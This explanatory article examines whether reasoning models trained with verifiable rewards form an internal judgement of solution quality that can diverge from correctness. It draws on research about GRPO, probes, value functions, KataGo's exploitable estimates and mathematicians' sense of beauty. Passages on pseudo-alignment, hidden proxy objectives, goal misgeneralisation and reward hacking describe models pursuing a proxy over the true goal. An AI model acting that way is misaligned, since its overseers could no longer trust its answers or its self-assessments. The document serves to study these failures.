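# Learned judgements of solution quality in reasoning models, and when they part from correctness

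## Reasoning models, their training, and what a hidden proxy would be

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In this chain of thought, which is ordinary text, the model restates the problem, tries a method, works through the algebra, perhaps drops that method for another, and then gives an answer. Training rewards the model when the answer is right. Researchers have begun to ask whether this training also gives the model an internal sense of whether a solution is going well, like the feeling many mathematicians report that an argument is right or beautiful before they have checked it. Such a sense would help a model choose which lines of work to keep. It could also be mistaken, and a model that relied on it would then accept wrong answers.

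In the broadest sense, an internal quality signal is anything inside a model that varies with how good its current solution seems. Whether training would produce one depends on what it rewards and what it leaves out.

### One training update, step by step

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models to fit them to human preferences, using rewards from a second model trained on people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces the later shift to tasks where a fixed function can score the answer without a preference model. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program or model that decides whether an output earns the reward is called the verifier. In a prominent demonstration, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero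 by RLVR alone, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The standard recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update runs as follows.

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 for each of the 32 problems in a training step.
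2. The verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it runs the code against tests. (DeepSeek added a separate reward for correct formatting.)
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the solution did against the others in its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
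4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in solutions with a negative one. A cap on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable.

Suppose four of the sixteen solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the sixteen were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, so training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions are rare. If all sixteen pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

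Plain GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the correct steps are penalised too, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. Developers can reward the steps separately, and *DeepSeekMath* reported better results when they did, but scoring each step can take much more computation. Singh and colleagues scored each step by letting the model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. On a small model, this beat plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the extra continuations made up 91% of all the text generated, and when both methods generated the same amount of text, step scoring finished 14.3 points behind. Their models had at most four billion parameters and wrote short solutions, so the size of the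 gap may not carry over to large reasoning models. Still, the extra computation helps explain why rewarding only the answer remains common.

### What the check leaves out

The usual verifier checks the answer but not the reasoning. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data for *DeepSeek-R1* because their correctness is hard to determine. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

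Rewarding answers can still improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this under the main assumption that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Sound solutions then have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If the assumption fails, for instance because a model has learned a false belief that happens to give right answers, the same update can strengthen the error. They also repeated a GRPO-style training run on a 32-billion-parameter model. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time. But for the median question among these, a second model judged the reasoning correct in only about 70% of the solutions with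 correct answers. The judge was a fairly small language model, so its own mistakes affect this figure. Still, the flawed solutions had earned full reward, and once every solution in a sampled group has the right answer, there is no further update to make the flawed ones less common.

The written reasoning also does not always produce the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning. They trained a three-billion-parameter model by RLVR on 40 tasks, and on 19 of them the answer came to depend less on the reasoning than before. On the tasks where it ended up depending very little on the reasoning, training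 the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy. The models were small and had no previous training in long reasoning, and on tasks with very large accuracy gains the answer came to depend more on the reasoning. Even so, a doubt or a reassurance in the written text is weak evidence about what drives a model's answer.

Some training methods check more than the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to score whole proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its scores to reward a second model that writes proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, a proof-writing model tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based part of the proof-writing model's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proofs. In answer-only RLVR, no part of the reward depends on the accuracy of the model's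 self-assessment.

### Solving a problem with no verifier

After training, the model works on problems without a verifier, so its own computation has to determine when to continue, backtrack or stop. Backtracking is any point in the chain of thought where the model reconsiders its own work. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) includes withdrawing a provisional result, questioning an earlier assumption, reworking a derivation and switching to a different approach. RLVR changes how often models backtrack. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning partway through training, and *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes a general drift under final-answer rewards towards trying out branches and revising them. An early, isolated repair often accompanies success, while late clusters of reversals more plausibly indicate that further effort is no longer helping.

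In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the points where a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. They sampled solutions from three open models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of the solutions contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer five to nine times on average before finishing. A word such as "wait" or "but" followed at least half of the earlier proposals and only about 2% of the final ones. Since the answer usually stayed the same, something else must distinguish the final proposal from the earlier ones. It could be growing confidence, but a fixed habit of re-checking a few times would produce much the same counts, so researchers turn to measurements inside the model.

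### Terms of measurement

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A model with 64 layers therefore produces 640,000 hidden states over a solution of 10,000 tokens. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. For example, they might take the hidden states at the end of a thousand solutions, half of them correct, fit a weighted sum that separates the correct from the incorrect, and test it on new solutions. If the probe classifies the new solutions accurately, the hidden states contain information about correctness, though the model may not use that information.

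Steering tests whether a model uses information in its hidden states. The researcher adds a chosen direction, which is a list of numbers, to the hidden states while the model runs and observes how its behaviour changes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average hidden state at moments of low stated confidence from the average at moments of high stated confidence, then added the difference to the hidden states when the model proposed an answer. The model became less likely to continue with a word like "wait".

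Confidence is a model's estimate that its answer is right, and there are three common ways to measure it. The first uses output probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas for this, the simplest of which multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token it wrote. The second is to ask the model for a number, as Cheng and colleagues did with a scale from 0 to 9. The third is to use a probe on the model's hidden states. These measures can disagree, so a claim about confidence is hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

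Calibration and AUROC measure different qualities of a confidence score. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence should be correct. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. At 0.85, the correct answer scores higher in 85% of such pairs, while 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, but it would be poorly calibrated if it were often wrong.

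Value, finally, is the expected reward from the present point onward if the model continues as it usually does. If a model reaches the right answer in three of four continuations from a half-finished solution, the estimated value there is 0.75. Value can differ from correctness. For example, a draft with an error in it has high value if the model nearly always catches that kind of error later. Older reinforcement learning recipes train a separate network to predict value, but GRPO does not. DeepSeek's stated reasons for omitting it include the resources the network requires and the difficulty of predicting the reward from a partial solution that the model may later revise. Any running estimate of value in a model trained by GRPO therefore has to be inside the model that does the reasoning.

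### Five claims

The suspicion that a reasoning model optimizes for its own judgement of quality rather than for correctness combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A quality signal is present in the model. Some measurement must track the quality of new solutions better than the difficulty of the problem or the length of the text would.
2. The model acts on it. Changing the signal must change whether the model goes on, turns back or stops.
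3. Reinforcement learning created or strengthened it. This calls for the same measurement on the same model before and after that training.
4. It disagrees with correctness in identifiable conditions. Scattered errors are not enough; there must be a kind of problem or solution, describable in advance, on which the signal misleads.
5. The model follows it when they disagree. In those conditions the behaviour must go with the signal and against correctness.

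A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted and usually agrees with it. A hidden proxy objective is a proxy inside a model that the model optimises for even where the proxy and correctness disagree. A model has one only if all five claims hold. The idea combines Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to fail once people optimise for it, with the possibility that training produces a system with its own aims. In reward hacking, by contrast, the faulty measure is the verifier, which is outside the model, and the model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

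These claims are easy to confuse. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses a synthetic reasoning task, observes that successful probes for correctness do not establish a direction that can guide a model towards the right solution. This is the gap between claims 1 and 2. Even steering results need careful interpretation. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final and earlier answer proposals. It changed backtracking about as strongly as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on the confidence the models stated. A direction can evidently control stopping without representing much of what the model reports as confidence.

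Claim 3 is hard to test because released models usually differ in more than one stage of training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 on factual questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.496 for V3 and 0.317 for R1, and the number of questions left unanswered was 480 for V3 and 81 for R1. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, before its chat training, and mixed supervised training into the process. In a smaller family of models, supervised training on reasoning text cut unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102, and the model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Even a comparison that did isolate reinforcement learning may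 show only sharpening, in which training raises a model's confidence in the answers it already favoured, right or wrong.

The measurement must also leave room for scores to rise after training. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) graded the same saved answers with different scorers. On mathematics, five scorers all found gains of 28 to 33 points from training. On code, two language-model judges already passed the untrained model on more than 95% of problems, which left less than five points for improvement. A probe that is nearly perfect on the base model would likewise leave too little room for improvement to settle claim 3.

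The sections that follow take the evidence by kind and state which of the five claims each kind bears on.

### An estimate and a goal

A driver uses a fuel gauge to judge how much petrol is left. If the needle sticks at full, the driver trusts a bad estimate and runs out. This driver wanted petrol and would have filled up on learning of the fault, whereas someone who wanted the needle itself to point to full might bend it.

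The same distinction applies to reasoning models. A model may use its quality signal as an estimate that helps it reach correct answers, or its behaviour may aim at a high signal for its own sake. The two look alike on most problems, because raising the signal and improving the solution usually go together. They can also look alike when the answer is wrong. A model that stops at a confident mistake has followed its signal where the signal disagrees with correctness, as claim 5 requires, but any system with an imperfect estimate will sometimes do that.

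Better evidence that the signal is a goal would come from cases where the model can discover that the signal disagrees with correctness. Confident wrong answers, even a long run of them, can't show whether the signal is a goal or an estimate. Suppose the model substitutes its answer back into the equation and gets a contradiction. If the signal is an estimate, it should fall, or the model should stop relying on it. If the model instead kept the answer and reworked the argument until the signal rose again, it would be behaving as though the signal were the goal.

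## Theory: why outcome training could create an internal quality signal, and why it could err

RLVR gives a model one score at the end of a solution, but the model makes thousands of choices while writing it. Some of those choices depend on how well the solution is going. Halfway through an algebraic argument, for example, a model can carry on or start again with another method, and it makes sense to carry on only if the current attempt is more likely to succeed than a fresh one. A fresh attempt's chance of success is about the same whatever has gone wrong in the current one, so the choice depends on judging the current attempt. A model that judges this well earns more reward. Since GRPO raises the probability of whatever the model did in its successful solutions, it should also strengthen the computations behind good judgements.

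### An evaluation without a value function

The 2026 essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste*, on the forum LessWrong, develops this idea. Its author is very probably Asvin G., a former number theorist. The essay describes joint work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that matches G. and Lindsey's *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). The Foresight Institute's profile *Asvin G* also lists an Anthropic fellowship from November 2025 to March 2026.

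The essay compares language models with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games. AlphaZero's network proposes moves and separately estimates the value of a position. A hand-written search procedure uses both outputs to pick a move, and training can improve the outputs but not the search. A language model has no separate value output or fixed search procedure. It explores by writing and then reading what it has written, and it has to construct its own evaluation of a line of work to decide whether to continue it. When a solution earns reward, the update applies to the whole chain of thought, so it also adjusts this evaluation.

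On this account, the model internalises the external reward and extrapolates it to unfinished attempts. The verifier therefore need not score every step, and it "only needs to anchor this internal proxy, not to be perfect". The essay compares this to how people acquire literary taste and scientific judgement from noisy and partial feedback. In mathematics and programming, small questions such as whether a step is valid or a program compiles keep the model's evaluation close to correctness. The essay attributes models' weaker taste in long-term research mainly to a lack of agency, meaning control over what they explore before feedback arrives. Models have no such control during pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict existing text.

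The evidence for this is indirect. G. and Lindsey found that models recognise and react to text they generated themselves, but only after the training that follows pretraining. Such training can evidently create a form of self-monitoring that the pretrained model did not need. But recognising one's own text is different from judging whether it is right. The model's internal evaluation is also only loosely tied to correctness, since the verifier corrects it only through finished answers to training problems and the model extrapolates everywhere else. The essay itself warns that exploration with new concepts is prone to drift, because the worth of a concept becomes clear only in hindsight.

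### The relation between policy and value

Standard theory expresses the idea mathematically. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this at textbook length. For a language model, the symbols mean the following.

- s is the state: the problem and all the text so far.
- a is an action: one possible next token.
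- π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to a in state s. The function π is called the policy.
- Q(s,a) is the total to expect after writing a, counting the final reward and any later bonuses, if the model continues in the best possible way.
- V(s) is the corresponding total for the state itself, before the model picks a token.
- τ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much variety is worth relative to reward.

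The relation between them takes four steps to derive.

1. In state s, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise the sum over tokens of π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)]. The second term is the bonus for variety, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly.
2. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't raise the total. This is true only if Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) is the same for every token.
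3. The sum in step 1 is an average of this common quantity, so the quantity equals the best achievable total, V(s). Rearranging gives log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ.
4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with Q values of 0.9 and 0.3, and τ is 0.2. The difference in Q, 0.6, divided by τ is 3, so the first token is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the second, which gives them probabilities of about 95% and 5%. V is 0.91, slightly above the larger Q because it includes the bonus for variety, so this "soft" value is not a plain probability of success.

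RLVR recipes more often penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model than reward variety. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the general solution for a drift penalty. It has the same form, except that the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability and the old model's replaces log π. If the verifier gives a reward only at the end, Q(s,a) for any earlier token is the value of the text with that token added. In the version in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), τ times the log-ratio then equals the change in value that the token brings, so the tokens that training has made likelier are those that improve the solution's prospects. The sum of the log-ratios from the first line onwards tracks how those prospects have changed, which is very close to an internal quality signal.

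### What the relation leaves open

All of this assumes an exactly optimal policy, and real training stops well short of that. Fitting the relation also doesn't show that a model has learned anything about correctness. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal in this sense for some reward function, though possibly a badly behaved one. Even a model never trained with a verifier therefore fits the relation, and its values may have nothing to do with right answers.

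In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply the same mathematics to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers. In one illustration, they changed "5 × 1.2" to "5 × 2.2" in a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay. They then compared the probabilities from a fine-tuned model with those from the same model halfway through fine-tuning. The log-ratio was low at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. This is a single easy problem, but it involved no reinforcement learning, so finding such a signal in a reasoning model would not show that RLVR had created it.

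The probabilities also depend only on differences between Q values. If both values in the example fall by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.1, the probabilities stay at 95% and 5% while V drops from 0.91 to 0.71. A model's next-token probabilities can therefore be the same in a promising solution and in a poor one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves more generally that any function can be the value function of the same policy under some reward. Knowing that reward comes only at the end removes this ambiguity. But computing the change in value then requires the old model's probabilities as well as the new one's, and the trained model has no copy of the old one to use while it generates a solution.

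A good policy may not need to estimate value. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective, although the value of its position also depends on how many parts are left. They then trained agents on 16 video games, some with a shared network and others with separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value. The separate action network held 37% more information about value than the shared network. However, it extracted about the same fraction of the value information available in its input, and the increase came from the situations the agent had visited. A network can therefore contain value information because its input contains a lot of it. Choices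 between continuing an attempt and starting again are a better place to look for a signal, because the right action there depends on the attempt's prospects.

Hidden states may also be a better place than output probabilities to look for a quality signal. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One scored a response by its log-ratio, as in the formula above, and the other by a weighted sum of hidden states. The log-ratio scores depended more on exact wording and were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. On new subjects such as mathematics and code, the log-ratio models did as well or better. In a separate test, log-ratio models learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to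 the start. They were 99.3% accurate on new examples but could not produce a single correct route, so a model can be much better at judging solutions than at finding them.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) derive the relation in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* to explain why they looked for neurons that predict value. They call it motivation rather than proof, which seems right.

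### Goals that match the reward only in training

If training does create such an evaluation, it need not track correctness everywhere. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the best-known version of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a trained model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through options for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. This objective may differ from the one used to select the model in training. They called the model pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

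In proxy alignment, one form of this, the model's own objective only tends to go with the training objective. A cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It would clean well in training, but later, given the chance, it would tip the dust back out and sweep again. A reasoning model that tried several approaches and kept whichever scored highest on its internal quality signal would be searching in roughly the 2019 analysis's sense, with the signal as its objective. A model could also switch between approaches out of habit, without scoring them, and then the analysis would not apply to it.

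Researchers call the corresponding behaviour goal misgeneralisation, whatever produces it inside the model. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to pursue a goal that earns high reward in training but not in unfamiliar environments. In a standard example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on game levels where a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

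*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximize average reward is susceptible to this failure when situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals lead to different outcomes on one training problem in a thousand, a model that follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training puts almost no pressure on it to change.

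RLVR corrects some errors in the quality signal. If the signal is high for many wrong answers in training, it lowers the model's reward, because the verifier rejects those answers. The errors most likely to survive are those the verifier misses, such as a high signal for flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer, and those on kinds of problem that training seldom includes. Wrong judgements on very hard problems can also go uncorrected throughout training, because GRPO doesn't update the model on a problem when every solution fails.

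### How a measure fails under selection

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites their work in its survey of reward hacking.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the true quality plus some error. The highest-scoring of many candidate solutions probably owes part of its score to a lucky error.
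- **Extremal.** The measure tracks quality over the ordinary range and stops doing so outside it. A signal that developed on one-page solutions may mean little for a hundred-page proof.
- **Causal.** The measure responds to something that goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Correct solutions may tend to be tidy, but tidying up a wrong one won't make it right.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the measure.

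*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues: a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. Nearly every imperfect signal meets this definition, so meeting it doesn't show how much harm a signal does, which depends heavily on the problems the model is given.

### A cue that is right 90% of the time

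Suppose that half of the solutions a model produces in training are correct, and that an internal cue fires on 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the incorrect ones. The cue serves as the model's approval of a solution. The table shows, per 1,000 solutions, how well approval indicates correctness in training and on hard problems, where only 5% of the model's solutions are correct.

| Setting | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Share of approved solutions that are correct |
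|---|---|---|---|
| Training (500 correct, 500 wrong) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Hard problems (50 correct, 950 wrong) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Hard problems, and the cue fires on 20% of wrong solutions | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The cue fires on nine in ten correct solutions and one in ten wrong ones in both of the first two rows, but the second row has far more wrong solutions. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.9 in both rows, so a researcher who measured only how well the cue ranks solutions would see no difference. In the third row the cue is also a little worse, as one might expect if mistakes on hard problems are subtler. Its AUROC falls only to 0.85, but four in five of the solutions it approves are wrong.

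A model cannot make up for this by working longer and rejecting solutions until one passes. Suppose that, in the second row, the model draws independent solutions until the cue fires. Each draw has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of being correct and approved, and a 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 chance of being wrong and approved. The search therefore stops on a given draw with probability 0.14, after about seven draws on average. However many draws this takes, the chance that the accepted solution is correct is 0.045 / 0.14, which is again 32%. With the weaker cue, it is 0.045 / 0.235, or 19%.

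A single draw produces an approved answer on 14% of problems, while up to 20 draws produce one on 95%. The share of problems with a correct approved answer rises from 4.5% to 31%, and the share with a wrong one rises from 9.5% to 65%. More search is therefore still worthwhile if someone checks the answers afterwards, but without a check it mostly produces approved answers that are wrong.

The result can be worse if problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half the model's solutions are correct on a tenth of the problems and none are correct on the rest, which still averages 5%. A single approved draw is still right 32% of the time, because the overall proportions of correct and wrong solutions are unchanged. But a model that keeps generating solutions until the cue fires will eventually accept one on every problem. It will be right on 90% of the easier tenth and on none of the others, so only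 9% of its accepted answers will be correct.

So far the model has only chosen among solutions. If it instead revises a solution until the cue fires, it may change the features the cue responds to without fixing the error, which is the causal kind of failure. At the extreme, revision makes the cue fire on 90% of wrong solutions, the same rate as for correct ones, and an approved solution is then no more likely to be correct than any other, at 5%.

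None of this requires the model to have its own aim. A model with an accurate estimate of how rarely it solved such problems could use it to give the cue less weight and report low confidence.

### Reward, estimates and goals

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by Alex Turner, makes a more general case against reading goals into trained models. Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning probably won't come to value reward for its own sake. Turner adds that reward is the wrong kind of thing to measure how good an outcome is. It acts on a network mechanically, "chiseling cognition" into it. For example, when someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led there. The person may come away wanting pizza, or the company of friends, with no particular desire for reward.

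Applied to RLVR, this means that a model rewarded for correct answers need not have reward, or a higher estimate of its own reward, as a goal. Training could still create a hidden proxy. If reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, it could strengthen a habit of accepting solutions that look finished. The claim fits AlphaZero less well, because its designers wrote its search to look for positions with a high estimated value.

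A deflationary view goes further and holds that finding an estimate of success inside a model reveals nothing about its aims, just as the driver's reliance on the fuel gauge was no sign of wanting a high reading. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, discusses a contrary idea about people, that the explicit representations of value in our brains are our values. In the research Aronowitz draws on, a person may represent both the expected value of an action and the intrinsic reward of an outcome. V belongs with expected value, because it predicts how well things will go by some standard, and someone can make that prediction without caring about the standard.

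This seems right about what a probe can establish, but it does little to help anyone who relies on the answers, because a model that stops when its estimate is high will return the wrong solutions in the table whether the estimate is a goal or a forecast. It is easiest to see how badly a genuine forecast can fail, and how hard the failure is to repair, in a system that displays its forecast.

### KataGo

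KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its network learned mainly from games the program played against itself, and the network's value output estimates the probability of winning from a given position. A search procedure looks ahead, applies the estimate to the positions it reaches, and favours moves that lead to high values. Anyone can read the estimate during the game.

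In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Its most effective strategy was the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker places a small group, lets KataGo encircle it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until the ring is almost beyond saving, so KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs, which suggests that those programs shared KataGo's misjudgement.

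Extra search did not reliably protect KataGo from the attack, which could still win when KataGo's search visited positions ten million times per move. A search deep enough to reach the capture would in principle reveal the danger. A shallower search checks the network's estimate against more estimates from the same network, so it does not correct an error they all share. Rejecting solutions until the cue fired had the same weakness.

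Most of the five claims hold for KataGo by design, because it has an internal estimate, self-play training shaped that estimate, and the search acts on it. The attack demonstrated the rest by finding a describable kind of position on which the estimate misleads, and by producing games that KataGo lost by following it. Reasoning models differ in two ways. First, nobody wrote a procedure that makes them follow an internal estimate, so experiments have to show whether they do. Second, ordinary mathematics problems aren't designed to exploit a model's errors, whereas KataGo's fault came to light only because someone trained an opponent to look for it. A reasoning model that searches through many of its own solutions for one that its signal rates highly might still find one that is rated wrongly, even without an adversary, as in the cue example.

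KataGo's developer responded to the attacks by adding positions from them to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A newly adapted cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attacker and another to the training data. Yet another cyclic attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. Both rates are lower than the original attack achieved against the undefended network, so retraining had made the attack harder. But new variations on the attack still won most games, even though the defenders knew which kind of position misled the estimate and could generate as many examples as they liked.

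## Surveys and experiments on mathematicians' sense of beauty and rightness

Many mathematicians report feeling that an argument is beautiful, or that an idea must be right, before they have a proof. They develop this feeling over years of work on problems that a proof eventually settles, which makes them the nearest human counterpart to a model trained on checked answers. Unlike KataGo's estimate of how a game is going, the feeling is not displayed for anyone to compare with the result. Psychologists have surveyed mathematicians about beauty and tested, mostly on other people, whether such feelings correlate with truth.

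### The testimony of mathematicians

In *Science and Method*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that the unconscious mind produces a great many combinations of ideas, nearly all of them useless. He thought a sense of beauty brings the harmonious ones, which tend to be useful, to conscious attention, and so determines which ideas a mathematician spends time checking. He admitted that this sense can fail. An idea that arrives with a feeling of certainty sometimes turns out to be false when the mathematician tries to prove it, and Poincaré observed that such an idea would nearly always have been elegant if it had been true.

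*Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) quotes Hermann Weyl's remark that when he had to choose between the true and the beautiful, he usually chose the beautiful. G. H. Hardy wrote that ugly mathematics has no permanent place in the world, and he regarded beauty as a property of the mathematics itself. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists Hardy's six marks of a beautiful proof: significance, generality, depth, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. Hardy thought that recognising them took a high degree of technical skill.

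The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota called all talk of mathematical beauty a "copout". Rota held that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful mean that it enlightens them, by showing them how the result fits with the rest of mathematics. Understanding usually comes slowly, but they remember it as a sudden flash, which Rota called the light-bulb mistake. Rota thought they speak of beauty instead of enlightenment because enlightenment comes in degrees, and mathematicians dislike concepts that do.

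Hardy's account predicts that skilled mathematicians will largely agree about which proofs are beautiful, while Rota's predicts that people will find a proof beautiful to the extent that they understand it. Testimony alone can't decide between them, because people are poor at explaining their own judgements. Inglis and Aberdein cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, were handed a photograph, and explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters handed over the photograph that the participant had rejected. About three-quarters of the time the participant did not notice, and many then gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. A mathematician could likewise have a reliable sense of rightness and a wrong theory of where it comes from, just as a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

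### What goes with beauty

Inglis and Aberdein recruited 255 mathematicians by email, 146 of them doctoral students. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, the researchers found four independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group consisted of words such as "careless" and "flimsy", which applied to almost none of the proofs. The five groups accounted for 45% of the variation in the ratings, so the four dimensions are a rough summary of how mathematicians judge proofs.

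The table gives the correlation between "beautiful" and some of the other adjectives. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings put the proofs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| precise | 0.28 |
| rigorous | 0.22 |
| accurate | 0.21 |
| simple | 0.08 |
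| difficult | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

Participants' ratings of proofs as "beautiful" and "simple" were almost unrelated, although many mathematicians and philosophers have held that a beautiful proof is a simple one. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people looking for an example of beauty think of simple proofs first because those are easier to remember. The ratings fit Rota's account better, since "enlightening" correlated fairly strongly with "beautiful". But "elegant" and "pleasing" correlated more strongly, and participants evidently had no trouble treating beauty as a matter of degree, since 73% chose one of the three middle options for "beautiful".

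The weak correlations with "accurate" and "rigorous" are the most relevant to whether beauty is a guide to correctness, but they are hard to interpret because the participants were describing proofs from papers and books. Most of these were presumably valid, and mathematicians would not count an argument they knew to be invalid as a proof. With so few errors in the sample, even a feeling that detects errors well would correlate only weakly with accuracy. The survey therefore measured taste among arguments that had mostly passed a check, which is narrower than Poincaré's filter.

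### How far mathematicians agree

In a second study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had 112 mathematicians rate the same proof from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection named after Paul Erdős's imaginary book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. The theorem is that for any finite set of points in the plane, not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with the closest pair consisting of a line through at least two of the points and another of the points off that line. If the line contained three of the points, some other such pair would be closer, which is a contradiction.

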